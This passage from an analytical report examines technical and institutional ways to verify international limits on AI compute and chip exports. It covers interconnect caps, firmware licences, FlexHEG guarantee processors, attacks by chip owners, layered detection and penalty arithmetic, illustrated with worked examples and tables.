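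Synthetic training data raises the same difficulty. A developer can have one model write millions of worked solutions, select the best and train another model on them. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing such data could come to account for most of the cost of training. The developer can also produce the data months before training, at a site that does no training.

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, without changing its parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives this as one reason why the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. Another reason is that fine-tuning may become powerful enough to make an existing model dangerous with only a small amount of further training.

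A rule could instead count all the computing that goes into a model, including what was used to generate the attempts and synthetic data it was trained on. The developer would add the computing used to generate each item to the total when that item entered a training set. This would cover reinforcement learning without restricting ordinary chatbots, but enforcement would depend more on records than on sensors, because the same answer might go to a customer today and into a training set next year, and no power meter could detect the difference. Inspectors would need to trace the training data back to the computing that produced it, then rerun a sample of the work to check it.

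Regulators could also keep counting only updates and lower the limit. This is simpler to measure, but developers would have an incentive to move more of their computing into generating data. The lower limit might also catch harmless fine-tuning, which many companies use to adapt models to their own products.

### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart consider communication between chips harder to fake than power use. They propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, which processed a batch of training data every 6.2 seconds. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send its gradients after every batch, at two bytes per parameter:

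405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second

A pod doing inference would need to receive only text. At 40,000 tokens a second and 17 bits per token, that comes to:

40,000 × 17 bits per second ≈ 85 KB per second

The difference is about 1.5 million-fold. Newer training methods compress gradients and send them less often, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, which leaves about 13 MB a second. They suggest a cap of one megabit (125 KB) a second, roughly a hundredth of that.

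The Covenant-72B run gives a rough idea of how much the cap would slow training. Its eight-GPU groups spent 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of computing, at up to 110 megabits a second. On links 110 times slower, each exchange would take about two hours and the whole run about seven times as long. Larger pods would compute faster and spend a larger share of their time waiting. The cap would be a serious obstacle, but developers would have a strong incentive to compress their data further, and regulators might have to keep lowering the cap.

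Operators could install the cap using network equipment with a switch that inspectors can see, without showing anyone their code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years. They also list several drawbacks:

- Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days at the capped speed. The switch would have to allow fast transfers occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours.
- The cap might rule out generating images, audio or video, because these files are much larger than text.
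- Cameras, inspections and radio shielding would have to rule out hidden connections.
- A government that left the agreement could quickly restore the fast links.
- A pod could still generate synthetic data, because text fits under the cap.

Reinforcement learning would be affected more than synthetic data, because each pod needs fresh copies of the changing model. With a fast transfer every 48 hours, a pod might be working from a two-day-old copy.

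A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The cap therefore works better for preventing the largest runs than for enforcing low limits.

### Inference-only chips and content review

Some companies already sell chips designed for inference, such as Groq's processors and Amazon's Inferentia. These chips aren't designed to prevent training, and Scher and Thiergart cite an example of someone training a model on Inferentia. A chip that a state could not adapt for training would take at least two years to develop, and longer to make in large numbers. It would also have to withstand training methods that developers invent specifically for it, which Scher and Thiergart say may be effectively impossible. Even if the design succeeded, a state could still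 use the chip to generate synthetic data and the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

Content review checks what inference is used for. A classifier that both governments had approved would read each prompt and answer, then report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of inference. The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a large project needs many queries. If it had an independent 1% chance of catching each violation, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. But false alarms would also accumulate, and human inspectors would have to examine flagged conversations that might contain state or commercial secrets.

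The verifier must also make sure that no query bypasses the classifier, and the rule must be clear enough for software to apply. A ban on all discussion of cybersecurity is easier to check than a ban on helping with cyberattacks. Synthetic data is even harder to check for, because a worked maths solution may look the same whether it is for a student or a training set. A reviewer might notice thousands of attempts at one problem, but would need the developer's records to confirm their purpose.

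### When the forbidden activity is research

An agreement might also ban research into better AI methods, because such methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to support or check such a ban. Telling training from inference would seldom be enough to check compliance, because an AI model can do banned research through inference alone, by working out ideas and writing code, and a permitted training run may use only well-known methods.

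Research experiments can also be very small. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s could do that much computing in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

For declared chips, Scher suggests using automated classifiers to look for forbidden research in a model's prompts, answers and tool use. Inspectors or software could also review the code and data for each training run. But users might disguise their requests from the classifiers, and better training data is hard to define, let alone recognise.

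Reviewing training code could hinder even a secret project. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so researchers with a small hidden cluster would want to test their ideas on more chips. If they used a large declared cluster, reviewers could spot a method that was not known before the ban. The review would not help if the project had enough hidden chips for the larger tests. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find them.

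## What can limits built into the chip enforce?

A limit built into a chip could stop forbidden work directly, for example by shutting the chip down when a licence expires, whereas sensors, audits and inspections produce evidence that somebody then has to act on. Such a limit could disable even a server that smugglers have taken to China. But the owner it is meant to restrain would have the chip, and that owner may be a government with years to defeat the limit. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), enforcement mechanisms are also still mostly policy proposals, not circuits that a chip company could build.

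### Counting operations

A meter on the chip would record how much computing it had done:

1. A counter goes up as the chip works.
2. A protected part of the chip signs the reading with the chip's secret key.
3. The owner sends the signed reading to the verifier.
4. The verifier adds up the readings from all declared chips and compares the total with the declared work.

The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and a hostile owner might be able to access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter.

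Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, are easier to meter securely than FLOP but provide less information. If 10,000 H100s ran for 90 days, their cycle counts would show only that they performed at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak speed, the actual total would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A cycle meter could expose secret work on chips that a declared facility reported as idle. Like a power reading, though, it could not show how efficiently the facility's other chips ran.

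### Licences that run out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a chip that works only while it has a valid digital licence. This licence is a small signed file, separate from the export licence that BIS gives a seller. It names one chip and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. The scheme works as follows:

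1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its secret key and returns it.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature, the identity number and the licence's serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has already used.
4. The firmware records the licence as used and counts down the allowance as the chip runs.
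5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

A chip that needs a licence to run doesn't need a network connection, because its owner can request licences by email and carry them to the chip on a drive. If the owner of a smuggled chip disconnected it, location verification would reveal almost nothing, but the chip would still stop once its licence expired.

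Researchers at RAND proposed a milder version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. Ten thousand smuggled H100s would then do the work of 100, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about eight years instead of one month.

The regulator must still decide correctly who should receive licences. In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly pretended that its servers were still in warehouses, so a request for licences to run them would have looked suspicious. But a buyer who claimed to be running the servers in Malaysia could have requested licences every week and forwarded them to China. The regulator would need a location check or an inspection to catch that.

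Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after chips provide signed proof that they have used their old ones.

### Caps on linked chips

Chips could themselves enforce pods, the small groups of chips with slow links between the groups that Scher and Thiergart would create with network switches. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to limit how many chips can work together. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the first, a "fixed set", which is a pod whose members are set in advance. Chips break down in every large cluster, so an owner would need a secure way to replace members. The second is an adjustable cap. Each chip checks the identity of every chip that tries to connect and accepts no more than the permitted number, which can be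 raised only by a signed message from the regulator.

Both limits would work offline, including on smuggled chips, but their effect depends on the speed allowed between groups. According to Ansari, BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB a second outside an approved group. That is about 70 times as fast as the best connections used to train Covenant-72B, so the limit would not have slowed that run. Ansari rates caps built into the chip as speculative, partly because training over slow links is improving quickly.

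Link caps also have a security weakness that licences lack. An owner may be able to join two capped groups by tampering with only a few devices and using them to pass averaged gradients between the groups, whereas using 10,000 unlicensed chips requires unlocking every one.

### A processor that applies agreed rules

Meters, licences and caps each do one job. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more general system called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second "guarantee processor":

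1. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read the instructions and data.
2. The guarantee processor counts the operations and checks what kind of work the chip is doing.
3. It exchanges encrypted records with the guarantee processors on other chips, so that together they can account for a whole training run.
4. It signs a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", which does not reveal the exact figure or the model.
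5. If the parties have agreed on enforcement, it also blocks work that breaks their rules.

The parties could change the rules by signing a firmware update. The guarantee processor would stop a chip that went too long without an update, perhaps three months. A disconnected chip could therefore run under the old rules until then, and its owner could install the next update from a drive.

This design could detect training presented as inference more directly than a power sensor could, because the guarantee processor would have access to the computation itself. It still could not determine the purpose of every computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws, where the computation may look the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

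| Mechanism | What it would detect | What it would block | Without a network connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Undeclared work at a declared facility | Nothing | Keeps counting, but someone must collect the readings |
| Expiring licence | Suspicious licence requests | Use of smuggled chips, or of chips at undeclared sites, once licences run out | Works |
| Link cap | Attempts to connect too many chips | Large training runs that need fast links | Works |
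| FlexHEG | False reports about training or other work | Any work that the rules forbid and the processor can recognise | Works until the next required update |

These entries assume that the chip has the mechanism and that nobody has defeated it.

### When the owner is the attacker

As with location checks, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and no deadline. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) assumes that the main threat is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. A state could spend much more, and its engineers might have helped design or manufacture the chip.

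The first defence is secure boot. When the chip starts, code in its permanent memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of code before running it, and each stage then checks the next in the same way. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the chip can also record a hash of each stage, so that attestation shows a remote verifier which code the chip loaded. A counter that only goes up prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version of the code.

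Software attacks matter most because they are easy to repeat. A flaw in one approved firmware version could unlock every chip that still accepts that version. Physical attacks usually require work on each chip, such as disturbing it so that a signature check wrongly passes, altering its circuits or extracting its keys. An attacker might also steal the regulator's signing key and issue unlimited licences, or add a hidden weakness during manufacturing.

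Petrie's 2025 design makes physical attacks harder by scattering thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Identical blocks could share a flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. Requiring signatures from several organisations would make a stolen key less useful.

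An enclosure can add tamper evidence or tamper response. Tamper evidence lets an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered with the chip. It may be enough against an owner who fears discovery, although inspectors still have to visit. It wouldn't deter a government that has openly abandoned an agreement. Tamper response addresses that case by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling it when sensors detect an intrusion. FlexHEG would need tamper response to guarantee future behaviour. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that nobody could bypass the check without making the device permanently inoperable.

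Neither kind is ready for AI accelerators. Most work on secure enclosures concerns small, low-power chips, while an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat that the enclosure must let out. Many sensors also need power, so a chip in transit might need a battery. False alarms could also disable working chips. If this happened to one chip in a thousand each year, a site with 100,000 H100s would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million.

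Past security failures may understate how secure chips can be. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* argues that attackers broke earlier protected processors (known as trusted execution environments, or TEEs) largely because few customers had demanded strong security. Intel, for example, removed one protection because it slowed its processors down. Governments could pay for better protection, but they would know it was strong enough only if an adversary tried to break it and failed.

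Ansari recommends making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of aiming for absolute protection. Gloria Z considers auditability the biggest problem, because outsiders have trouble checking what a finished chip contains. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the FlexHEG design and taking apart a sample of finished components to confirm that they match it.

### How long a rollout would take

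Firmware limits could be the first to be deployed. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version of expiring licences would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, so an update could work on chips that Nvidia has already sold, if their owners install it. BIS could make installation a condition of future purchases. Smugglers would not install it, just as they would not install a location update, so it would mainly protect against diversion of chips that legitimate owners still hold.

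*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding equipment to existing servers. For example, a new network card could act as the guarantee processor. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the card from the chip it monitors.

A new chip design would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading accelerators, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted the hardware in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre construction.

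A simple example shows what a delay costs. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million would date from that year if the whole industry grew as fast as Nvidia did. Suppose design work starts in January 2027 and every accelerator sold from January 2029 has built-in limits. Their share of all the capacity ever sold then depends on how fast production grows:

| End of year | Production stays at 13 million a year | Production doubles every year |
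|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 18% | 51% |
| 2030 | 31% | 76% |
| 2031 | 40% | 88% |
| 2032 | 47% | 94% |

Faster growth in chip production would make chips without limits a small minority sooner, but there would also be more of them. By the end of 2028, the world would have about 59 million H100-equivalents without limits if production stayed flat, and about 200 million if it doubled every year. With doubling, each year of delay would add more of these chips than had been sold in all the years before it.

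These old chips could still be used to break a fixed rule long after they stopped being competitive at the frontier. A treaty with a fixed threshold would therefore have to deal with them until they wore out.

### Why some governments and customers might want limits

Built-in limits would work continuously, unlike inspections, and could be less intrusive. A FlexHEG chip could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or letting a rival's inspectors into the building. A government may care more about that than about the cost of the hardware.

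Chipmakers might gain customers by adding these limits. CNAS (2024) notes that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences, and Intel sells processors whose extra features customers pay to unlock. Later that year, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with an approved set of security features from new export restrictions. Nvidia could then add the features in exchange for more predictable sales. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests phasing in such requirements, because some of the features need years of development.

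### An off-switch as a target

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in off-switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and other systems where a shutdown could be dangerous. It likens a chip that has an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

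A chip that relies on expiring licences has no "off" command for a hacker to send, and regulators could exempt GPUs in medical or radar equipment. But an attacker who stopped the regulator from issuing licences could eventually shut down every chip that depended on them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backup copies of the signing keys, and alternative ways to deliver licences. These measures would protect against a short outage, but if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently.

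Governments could also abuse the switch. The United States might withhold licences from an ally during a trade dispute, and Ansari expects many states to find that kind of leverage unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any rule. But if every renewal needed every state's signature, any one state could shut down all the chips by refusing, and if a majority were enough, the majority could shut down the minority's chips. A version of FlexHEG that only verified claims would avoid this danger, but it could not stop a violation.

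Foreign customers are already suspicious of American chips. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, Nvidia rejected a Chinese complaint that its H20 chip contained kill switches and tracking functions. A real off-switch would confirm that fear, and Chinese companies can now buy domestic accelerators instead. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might accept an off-switch if they couldn't get American chips without one, but they would have a strong reason to look for another supplier.

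### Chips outside the scheme, and false confidence

Huawei would not have to add the limits to its chips unless China joined an agreement. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make chips could gradually leave FlexHEG by producing its own without the guarantee processor. They also expect that some users will always have access to chips outside the scheme, so FlexHEG would mainly govern the largest projects. But FlexHEG could keep a frontier model encrypted so that it would run only on approved chips, which would make unapproved chips less useful to anyone hoping to copy the model.

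RAND researcher Lennart Heim has been cautious about what chips can prove and enforce. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues thought it was impossible at the time to check a customer's work in detail without seeing its code or data, though they thought protected processing was close to making this possible. In a paper, Heim, Girish Sastry and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". FlexHEG's supporters reply that a guarantee processor could inspect the code and data inside the sealed enclosure and release only the result. This would keep the code and data private if the enclosure is secure, but nobody has yet demonstrated that security for a large cluster.

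False confidence in on-chip limits would do the most harm if governments had already relaxed other controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable limits could reduce the need for broad export restrictions, but says the confidence required might be extremely high. If BIS allowed 100,000 locked accelerators into China and engineers there found a firmware flaw a year later, BIS could not take the chips back. If the chips were still barred from China, the same flaw would help only the owners of smuggled ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore treats firmware limits as an addition to export controls, expecting them to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to stop every one.

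## How well do the checks work together?

Enforcers can layer checks so that an evader who gets past one may still be caught by the next. Layering adds more protection when the checks fail for different reasons. An evader may also avoid a well-guarded route, and an alarm achieves little unless someone follows up on it.

### How detection chances combine

Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations and fail independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them catches a given violation is:

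1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

If three checks each catch half of violations, but the same bribe or forged record defeats all three, together they still catch only half. Most real checks fall somewhere between sharing every weakness and sharing none. If an evader has a 30% chance of finding a weakness that all the checks share, no number of checks can catch more than 70% of violations.

In the Keelung case, Nvidia's and Super Micro's checks allegedly failed together because both relied on the same buyer's documents and on dishonest employees. Taiwanese customs officers, who worked for neither company, stopped the last 56 servers.

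| Shared weakness | Checks that can fail together | A check that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| False ownership records | Export licences, foundry questionnaires, cloud customer checks | Tracing who really pays |
| Dishonest staff at the seller | Due diligence, the seller's own site audits | A visit by government officers |
| A firmware flaw | Location checks, on-chip meters, expiring licences | Power sensors outside the chip |
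| An uncooperative host government | Site visits, electricity records, staff interviews | Satellites, foreign intelligence |
| A small and loyal team | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews | Reruns of declared work |

The firmware row matters most for plans that rely on the chip. Location checks, meters and licences may not be independent safeguards, because they may all depend on the same secret key and startup code. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies.

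### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that could verify compliance from start to finish, covering both declared and undeclared computing. They propose six:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records from the AI chips | Chips may have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
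| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with reruns | Measurements leave a margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

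Adding checks raises the chance of catching a violation, but only if they cover every way of cheating. A system that catches 99% of false declarations and 20% of hidden clusters will catch about 20% of evaders who know these rates, because they will build hidden clusters.

The layers are "largely independent", but not completely. Chips that block forbidden work could make a hidden cluster useless, but to make sure that every chip had this feature, someone would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that search to rely on staff, intelligence agencies and satellites, so the on-chip layer would depend on the other layers for its hardest task.

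Layers can also strengthen each other. A state trying to defeat a chip's security needs people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design, and any of them might reveal the effort. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research could reduce these numbers and weaken the three layers that depend on people.

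### What remains when a government refuses entry

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by the access each one needs:

| Access needed | Methods | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, shell companies, domestic chips |
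| The state's permission to enter | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden hardware, altered logs |
| Agreed rules for chip design | Location tracking, automatic reports from chips | Modified firmware, false locations |

If a state expels inspectors, the five methods in the top row remain, though electricity data may then have to come from spies. Wasil and colleagues compare the combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. For example, inspectors can use a whistleblower's report or a chip's automatic alarm to decide where to go, and bank records can help confirm what the whistleblower said.

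### Which combinations are enough, and against whom

Koopmanschap and Barten consider certain combinations of checks technically sufficient for two of their three problems. For known facilities, they combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and reruns, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. For new chips, they combine tracking from the factory to a monitored site, a presumption against transfers elsewhere, and a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They offer no such combination for the third problem, small hidden clusters. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, a large omission because a government would have to let inspectors live beside its most valuable computers.

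Baker and colleagues design their layers for a state determined to hide a violation. They think any one layer could verify compliance if fully built, but the technical layers still need years of development, and it is unclear how well the human ones would work. Wasil and colleagues also assume the adversary is a state, and they do not claim that any particular set of methods would be enough.

None of these works proposes a combination of checks to catch an ordinary smuggler, who is a much weaker opponent than a government. A smuggler cannot close a country's airspace or order a bank to withhold records. Location checks, visits by officers with no stake in the sale, and payment tracing depend on different people and equipment, so together they would probably catch many resale schemes even if each was fairly weak. A company hiding a cluster has more money than a smuggler, but it also has more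 staff who could expose it, and its own government can send in the police. A government that evades the rules can block most of these checks.

### When evaders change route

Suppose an evader who cares only about avoiding detection has a 40% chance of being caught smuggling, 30% running a hidden site and 15% renting under a false name. Doubling the detection rate for smuggling to 80% would not affect this evader, who would already choose to rent. Raising the rate for renting to 50% would increase the evader's chance of being caught only to 30%, because the evader would switch to a hidden site.

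*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model from the think tank RAND in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Closing a cheap route to the capability can therefore make some evaders give up, even if a more expensive route stays open. But in the model, falling costs also steadily increase the number of actors who want the capability.

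The most discussed possible shift is from buying chips to renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the chip controls. Chinese organisations did rent chips that they could not legally import, so the route existed, but this doesn't show that they would otherwise have bought smuggled chips. BIS did not quantify the computing involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

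Smuggling also continued while renting was legal. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis's data, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each H100 and its share of the other equipment use 1.3 kilowatts, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025. Smuggling and renting may both have grown with demand. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a better chance of buying some chips under licence, so a fall in smuggling this year would not prove that they had moved to the cloud.

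Evidence for a shift in the other direction, from renting back to smuggling, is also weak. Vendors in Shenzhen have been offering B300s since the November rule, but the rule is less than three weeks old. Shipments already on their way may arrive until 21 December, and existing rentals can continue until 17 February 2027. Comparing rental volumes and black-market prices before and after those dates would give better evidence. In the clearest case of substitution so far, which was lawful, Nvidia designed the RTX 4090D to fall just below the export limit.

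Regulators can reduce displacement by tightening several routes at once, as the November rule does for cloud rentals, transit countries and chip factories. They can also combine checks as conditions of a lawful sale. Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a Chinese buyer to screen its remote users, and caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A dishonest buyer could defeat the screening, but the cap would still limit how many chips it could misuse.

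An evader might use several methods of evasion for a single violation. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation, though changes in AI workloads could undermine the detection method. Someone who combined rented servers with smuggled ones would be harder to catch, because no cloud provider would have records of both.

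### From an alarm to a penalty

Detection deters an evader when:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies this condition, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, to AI agreements. It holds for evaders who must stay hidden, because one mistake can ruin them. But a state that no longer cares about being discovered can attack the checks as often as it likes.

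US fines can reach twice the value of the unlawful sales. If a smuggler's profit is 20% of that value, a fine of this size deters smuggling once the chance of paying it exceeds 10%. Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million for $126 million of equipment (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Such fines are a much weaker deterrent for a front company with no money to pay them.

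By Gerut's count, BIS announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 over semiconductor technology sent to China. About $347 million came from Applied Materials and the design-software company Cadence, neither of which was accused of smuggling AI chips.

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* models a voluntary agreement in which larger fines deter cheating but may also discourage developers from joining. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging them, and reducing mistaken penalties helps both to deter cheating and to encourage developers to join.

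Penalties are also slow. In one case that Gerut describes, three men allegedly tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, using forged end-user papers from Thailand. One company's compliance check stopped the order. The group allegedly tried again with 500 servers and failed again, but prosecutors did not bring the case until March 2026. If a blocked order has no consequences, a smuggler can keep trying. Someone with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Sellers would therefore need to report refused orders to BIS and to each other.

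For a use limit, the time available to detect a violation depends on the size of the cluster and of the run. Ten thousand H100s need about a month for 10^25 FLOP but only three days for 10^24, so a monthly check might interrupt the larger run but would find the smaller one only after it had finished. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to its frequency. They see little benefit in detecting a violation a few hours sooner when questions to the operator and political decisions take days.

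More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites are cheating, and each of three independent checks catches half the cheats but wrongly flags 2% of honest sites a month:

| Visit a site when | Cheating sites flagged | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One particular check raises an alarm | 5 | 20 |
| Any of the three does | 8 or 9 | 58 |
| At least two do | 5 | 1 |

An enforcer could use the sensitive rule to decide whom to question and the stricter one to decide whom to visit. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation, from requests for clarification to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. Wasil and colleagues add that the response should fit the offence, so small-scale smuggling should bring a milder response than a forbidden training run.

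### An example: 500 silent chips

Suppose a company near Kuala Lumpur has 2,000 H100s that regularly answer location checks, and 500 of them stop on the same day. The dates below are assumptions, chosen to show where time goes:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner disconnects 500 chips and ships them to China |
| 7 | The chips are still silent while the other 1,500 reply, so the verifier alerts BIS |
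| 14 | The owner says the chips are in storage; in China, they start training a model |
| 35 | A US officer, after arranging the visit with the Malaysian government, finds them missing |

By day 35, the chips have been running for three weeks at 40% of their peak speed and have performed about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just over a third of a 10^24 FLOP run. The visit comes before the run is finished, but BIS cannot switch the chips off or retrieve them. It can refuse the company more chips and seek a penalty, which would matter most if the company was planning further orders.

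Each step also has to succeed. If the alarm works 90% of the time, a visit follows in time in 70% of cases, the officer recognises the diversion in 90% and a penalty follows in half, then the chance of punishment is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 28%

A more accurate location check could raise this to at most 32%, while making a penalty certain would double it to 57%. If Malaysia blocked the visit, the United States could respond by tightening restrictions on exports to the company. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes this power in the 2022 rules.

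Staffing also limits how many alarms BIS can investigate. If 1,000 sites were monitored and 2% of them raised a false alarm each month, BIS would make about 240 wasted visits a year, equal to 13% of the checks it completed in fiscal 2025. At 10%, it would make 1,200, about two-thirds of the fiscal 2025 total, and officers would have little time left for buyers whose chips cannot respond to a location check.
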